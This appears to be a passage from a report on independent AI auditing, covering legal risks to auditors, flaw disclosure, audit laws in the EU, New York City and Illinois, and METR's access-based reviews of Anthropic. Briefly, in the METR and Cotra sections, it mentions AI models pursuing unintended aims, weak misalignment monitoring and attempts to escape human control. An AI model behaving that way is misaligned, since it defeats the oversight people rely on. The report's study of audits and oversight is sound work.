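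Auditors now seem unlikely to be prosecuted merely for breaking a website's terms, but civil lawsuits are a bigger worry. Consumer Reports (2022) found that fear of being sued significantly hinders public-interest researchers, and it recommended changes to contract and copyright law as well as to the CFAA. The journalist in the tooling study wanted an exemption from the CFAA more than any new right of access, and described the lawyering behind a single tool as "insane". An exemption would help, but it wouldn't prevent other legal claims or have restored the Ad Observer accounts.

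One civil society auditor acknowledged that companies had not often acted on these legal risks, but expected that to change once audits became threatening enough. Besides legal reform, Ojewale and colleagues propose legal funds or free legal services for auditors who face retaliation.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Another way to reduce the risk is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows set rules. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits, while a technical one, which the Ad Observer team lacked, protects their accounts.

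Both kinds had wide support at an online workshop in October 2024, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Stanford, MIT, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) and Humane Intelligence, which Rumman Chowdhury runs, organised the workshop. Raji spoke there. Steed was not a listed speaker and came to Princeton only the following year, so CITP's part in these proposals isn't his work.

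Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that existing law covers security testing and should also explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful output. The Justice Department's policy doesn't explicitly cover these tests either. Geiger asked for real examples of research that legal fears had stopped, to help persuade lawmakers. Such examples are hard to collect because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave few records.

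The workshop also discussed what researchers should do once they find a fault. In software security, a researcher normally tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI had no such routine, and that he simply wrote a paper and posted it online. It also isn't clear whom to tell when other companies have built products on a faulty model.

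Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. It would extend model cards, the documents that describe a model and its intended uses, and add automatic checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. The kinds of flaw the scheme covers would change as people found new uses for a model. The dispute process probably matters most for audits, because a vendor may well argue that a biased answer is acceptable, which it would rarely do for a crash.

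Speakers differed on how far the comparison with software holds. Chowdhury thought AI was harder to test because its behaviour is probabilistic and its harms are difficult to define. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon, replied in effect that AI is software, and that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen. Her point applies better to a leak of training data than to an unfair hiring test, where the right remedy may be to stop using the product.

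Giving a company private notice before publication doesn't have to weaken an audit. The Gender Shades team also told the companies first, but kept control of the publication date. A disclosure scheme that let the company delay publication would take away much of an outsider's advantage.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said at the workshop that the company recruits outside experts to attack its models, works with specialist assessors such as government AI safety institutes, and supports independent research. Each of these arrangements depends on OpenAI choosing, partnering with or funding someone. As she described them, none protects researchers who test its models without an invitation. Ahmad also pointed out that there is no clear framework for judging which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and on what subjects.

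### Standards and test methods

The catalogue has more tools for standards than for anything else, yet the interviewees wanted better ones. Some found the existing checklists too vague, and others found them too narrow because they covered fairness but not privacy or whether the product worked. A civil society auditor worried that lawmakers were writing audits into policy before anyone had answered the question "What are we auditing for?"

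An interviewee at a large technology company suggested a "must, could, should" scheme. "Must" is a legal minimum in non-technical language. "Should" gives precise and feasible ways to comply, and "could" covers best practice for companies that want to go further. For a CV-screening tool, the law might say that the vendor must not disadvantage women. Official guidance might add that the vendor should check selection rates against the four-fifths rule and could ask rejected applicants about their experience.

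Ojewale and colleagues report this scheme as one person's preference. It would give engineers a definite target, but if only the "must" is binding, a vendor could skip the exact test and still argue that it had complied with the law. They themselves recommend standards that cover more than fairness, fit the particular use and work in practice, and they want affected people involved in writing them.

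Interviewees also doubted some methods that auditors already use. The most popular performance analysis tool the researchers found on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It uses a rule from game theory that adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

Suppose the CV tool gives an applicant 50 points when it has no information about them. It gives 70 points with only the applicant's experience, 60 with only the postcode, and 90 with both. Experience adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. The postcode adds 10 or 20, so its share is 15, and the two shares add up to the 40-point rise.

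Those numbers describe how the tool reached the score, but not whether a postcode should count or what a rejected applicant could do differently. Ojewale and colleagues cite researchers who argue that such values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for answering those questions. Also, to score someone on experience alone, the software usually substitutes other postcodes, and some of the resulting applicants may be implausible. A government auditor raised a similar objection to altering inputs in general, because the combinations might not resemble anyone who uses the system.

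Outsiders can check a method only if they can see it. In the preprint, 22% of all tools were proprietary, but the share was about 30% for performance analysis tools and 42% for tools that explain a model's decisions. Ojewale and colleagues want funders and policymakers to favour open-source tools, or at least to make developers publish their methods. They also suggest that lawmakers consider requiring auditors to publish their reports and explain how they did the work.

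A test can be too narrow even if its code is open. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop talk based on the same interviews, adds a case study in which language models performed unevenly across six languages. A good result in English may therefore not hold for people who use the product in another language.

### Audit reports, upkeep and funding

The researchers found no registry or other platform where auditors could post their reports for journalists and campaigners to use. Raji and her co-authors had already proposed a registry in *Outsider Oversight*. Without one, each auditor has to win public attention separately, and a regulator can't easily see that three audits of the same product found the same fault. One interviewee said people who design audits should put as much work into the penalties that follow as into the audits themselves. Ojewale and colleagues recommend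 that audit reports make specific demands, such as a recall, a product update or a change to the marketing.

Several interviewees asked for long-term funding, especially for maintenance. Grants often pay for building a tool, but its developers then have to keep it working. The journalist suggested giving tools an expiry date so that nobody relies on one that is no longer accurate. Ojewale and colleagues want lawmakers who write audit requirements to set aside money for tools. They also suggest handing some tools to organisations such as the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that already maintains several.

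They report that all the interviewees wanted shared infrastructure, though some preferred to build their own tools. A government auditor said that existing tools would only complicate the work, and an internal auditor said that owning the test infrastructure gave the team power within the organisation. A central library of new toolkits might therefore go largely unused. Paying to maintain the scrapers and data donation tools that auditors already depend on seems safer.

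## How audit laws and rival proposals compare with Steed's case

The auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted data, legal protection and money for people who work without a contract. Most audit laws instead require companies to hire an auditor. The EU, New York City and Illinois all do this, but only the EU also gives independent researchers a right to a company's internal data.

| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What the public gets | What follows a bad result |
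|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | All relevant data and premises | The report, minus confidential parts | A plan for fixing the faults; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A regulator vets researchers, who find their own funding | Data the regulator approves | The research, free of charge | Nothing automatic |
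| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's vendor | The law leaves this open | A summary of the results | Nothing automatic; fines only for skipping the audit or the notices |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | Recommendations; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law |

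### The EU's two kinds of auditor

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for a yearly audit of whether it meets those duties. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it can't stay for more than ten years or take a fee that depends on the result. These rules resemble safeguards that Raji and colleagues found in older industries. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, and the researchers' evidence for reform was strongest for that arrangement.

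The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or to justify not following a recommendation. The platform may remove confidential material from the public report, but regulators get the full version.

Article 40 comes closer to what Steed and his co-authors mean by an external auditor. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, and if the regulator approves, it makes the platform hand over the data. The platform therefore can't choose which researchers get access. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish the results. A platform can object that a request endangers security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

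This right covers only research into "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, on the largest platforms, so it wouldn't help anyone auditing a hiring tool sold to employers. A newspaper wouldn't normally qualify, although journalists had the best record in Birhane and colleagues' survey. Non-profit groups outside universities can use a separate provision, but only for data that is already publicly accessible.

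### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, using the same arithmetic as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no pass mark, so the made-up CV tool that scored 0.70 could stay in use as long as the employer published the figure and notified candidates. Publishing it might invite a discrimination lawsuit under other laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the city can impose daily penalties on employers who break Local Law 144.

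On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that made Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York already required such companies to disclose how they manage risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

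The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power is exempt. The Act is about catastrophes, meaning a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover wrongful benefit cuts or biased hiring, which take up much of Steed and his co-authors' work.

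Each developer writes its own safety framework. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover but doesn't set how strict the developer must be on any of them. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following the framework, so developers have a reason to promise little in it.

The auditor and developer can't hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. It can also restrict the auditor's note-taking and require that documents be read on its premises. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that threatens security from the published report, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts. Illinois officials, unlike the European regulators, get the same redacted version as the public.

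Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A first penalty could reach about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and a smaller share for larger ones. A negative audit doesn't itself trigger a penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework.

The Act does less for people outside the company. Its whistleblower rules protect the developer's own risk staff, but it has no safe harbour for independent researchers. Anyone can report a serious incident to the state's emergency management agency. The agency and the attorney general must review reports from developers, but they don't have to review those from the public.

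Federal lawmakers, state legislators and companies have made other proposals for outside assessment. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes how widely they vary. Some would have a government body assess and approve AI systems before release, and others would place third parties inside AI companies. If a government chose and paid those third parties, they could have deep access without depending on the company for their contract, a combination that audits under the EU, New York City and Illinois laws don't offer.

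### What the rival proposals offer

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make the strongest case for working with the company in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that public information rarely shows exactly how a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Yet some details have to stay secret because they would help someone steal or misuse a model. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want expert AI auditors to do the same, and to examine the whole company, including its security and how it uses models it never releases.

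Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", indicating how much an audit can establish. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. The fourth would involve continuous checks strong enough to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. They admit that the third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

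Grades of this kind would have helped in the HireVue case. The company could still have quoted ORCAA's favourable sentence, but readers would have seen from a low grade beside it how little the audit covered.

Brundage and colleagues propose reforming the usual audit, in which a company hires its auditor. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from wider auditing, but their proposed rules would also constrain those organisations.

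The Center for Democracy and Technology is more wary, warning that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important causes of risk, leave out the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, some proposals would let private organisations certify models, which would amount to officially approved audit washing if the tests were narrow.

The group thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But independence doesn't make up for a poor test, and the group points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, or to predict how people will use a system.

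The Federation of American Scientists focuses on who chooses and pays auditors. It wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, assign them to audits and pay them from an industry fee. The federation argues in its memo that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors should do the technical work under government supervision.

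Of the three proposals, this is the closest to *Outsider Oversight*, with its oversight board and central fund. Its funding would also be practical, since Illinois already plans to charge developers for the cost of running its law. But the federation's fee is opt-in, and companies have less reason to join if they have more to hide. The clearinghouse would also do little to help journalists or academics investigate products they haven't been assigned.

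### Is inside access worth a contract?

The best evidence for inside access comes from METR's work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

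However, examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after making small changes to wording and method. That is a good result under those terms, although METR could publish only because Anthropic let it.

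In the same month, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues, much as Brundage and colleagues do, that evaluators should see what the public can't and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Six METR employees got company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic could still require some redactions.

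Anthropic used that power heavily in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers move faster. Under its terms, METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

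Brinsa (2026) shows in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* how much the wording of a public report can matter. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may well have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

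METR also published a more important disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redactions aren't always this damaging. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR exercise on the risks of AI agents inside the companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators stated that none of the redacted information was important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they marked.

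METR was probably an internal auditor in its work for Anthropic under Birhane and colleagues' contract test, yet it published criticism, as they expect external auditors to do. Its access was valuable, and the main drawback of the arrangement was that Anthropic controlled what the public could read. A law could preserve such access and reduce the company's control, for example by requiring that regulators receive the full report, as the EU does.

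The value of access also depends on what the auditor is investigating. An auditor can't measure how fast Anthropic's research is going without access to the company. For an audit like Gender Shades, which needed only the products' outputs, a contract for access would have added little and might have barred the auditors from naming the companies.

### Do mandated audits change conduct?

New York City has the most developed audit mandate in American law, but few employers appear to have responded to it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only nineteen published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

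Steed's co-author Briana Vecchione worked on a larger check. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. An employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't tell a company that doesn't use such a tool from one that uses it without disclosing it. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported selection ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with low ratios may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

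The city did little to find out which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

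These numbers cover only paperwork, so they don't show whether any employer fixed or dropped a biased tool, or whether more women or Black applicants got jobs. An employer might have dropped a tool because of the law and never published anything. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and that study may fill part of this gap.

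So the New York record is strong evidence against a law that lets employers decide whether they are covered, sets no failing score and is rarely checked by the agency, but it is weaker evidence against mandates in general. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Illinois avoids the coverage problem, because revenue and computing power are easier to verify than how much an employer relies on software. It only partly fixes the lack of a failing score, because developers set their own thresholds.

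### Do standards have to come first?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing AI developers is "putting the cart before the horse". She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An audit can then establish only that a company did what it said it would do, which may have been the wrong thing.

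Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could help write the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, and it would be harder for a company to get away with picking a friendly one.

Illinois has mandated audits before the standards for them are established. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside AI assessment as nascent. The EU took a similar approach to platform audits, and Srba found the resulting reports inconsistent. CAISI's long list of open measurement questions suggests that more precise rules won't come quickly.

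New York City's law had an exact formula, but that didn't fix the law's problems. The tests are so standardised that the auditing firm Eticas built software to automate them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, still identified problems with the reliability of the data, the groups that the tests cover and the ratios themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

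There is also a case for not waiting. Brundage and colleagues note that in many industries serious oversight began only after a disaster, and they want pilots and practices borrowed from older fields in the meantime. Companies may also have little reason to agree on a standard until a law depends on it. Illinois left about eighteen months between signing the Act and the first audit duties, which allows some work on standards but perhaps not enough.

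The order matters less for some duties than for others. Before anyone agrees on audit standards, a government can require companies to disclose where they use AI, report incidents and give researchers data. Those duties would help people find the harms that the standards should cover. Steed and his co-authors also put finding harms before choosing standards in their four stages of an audit. But an auditor can't honestly certify a model as safe without knowing what counts as safe.
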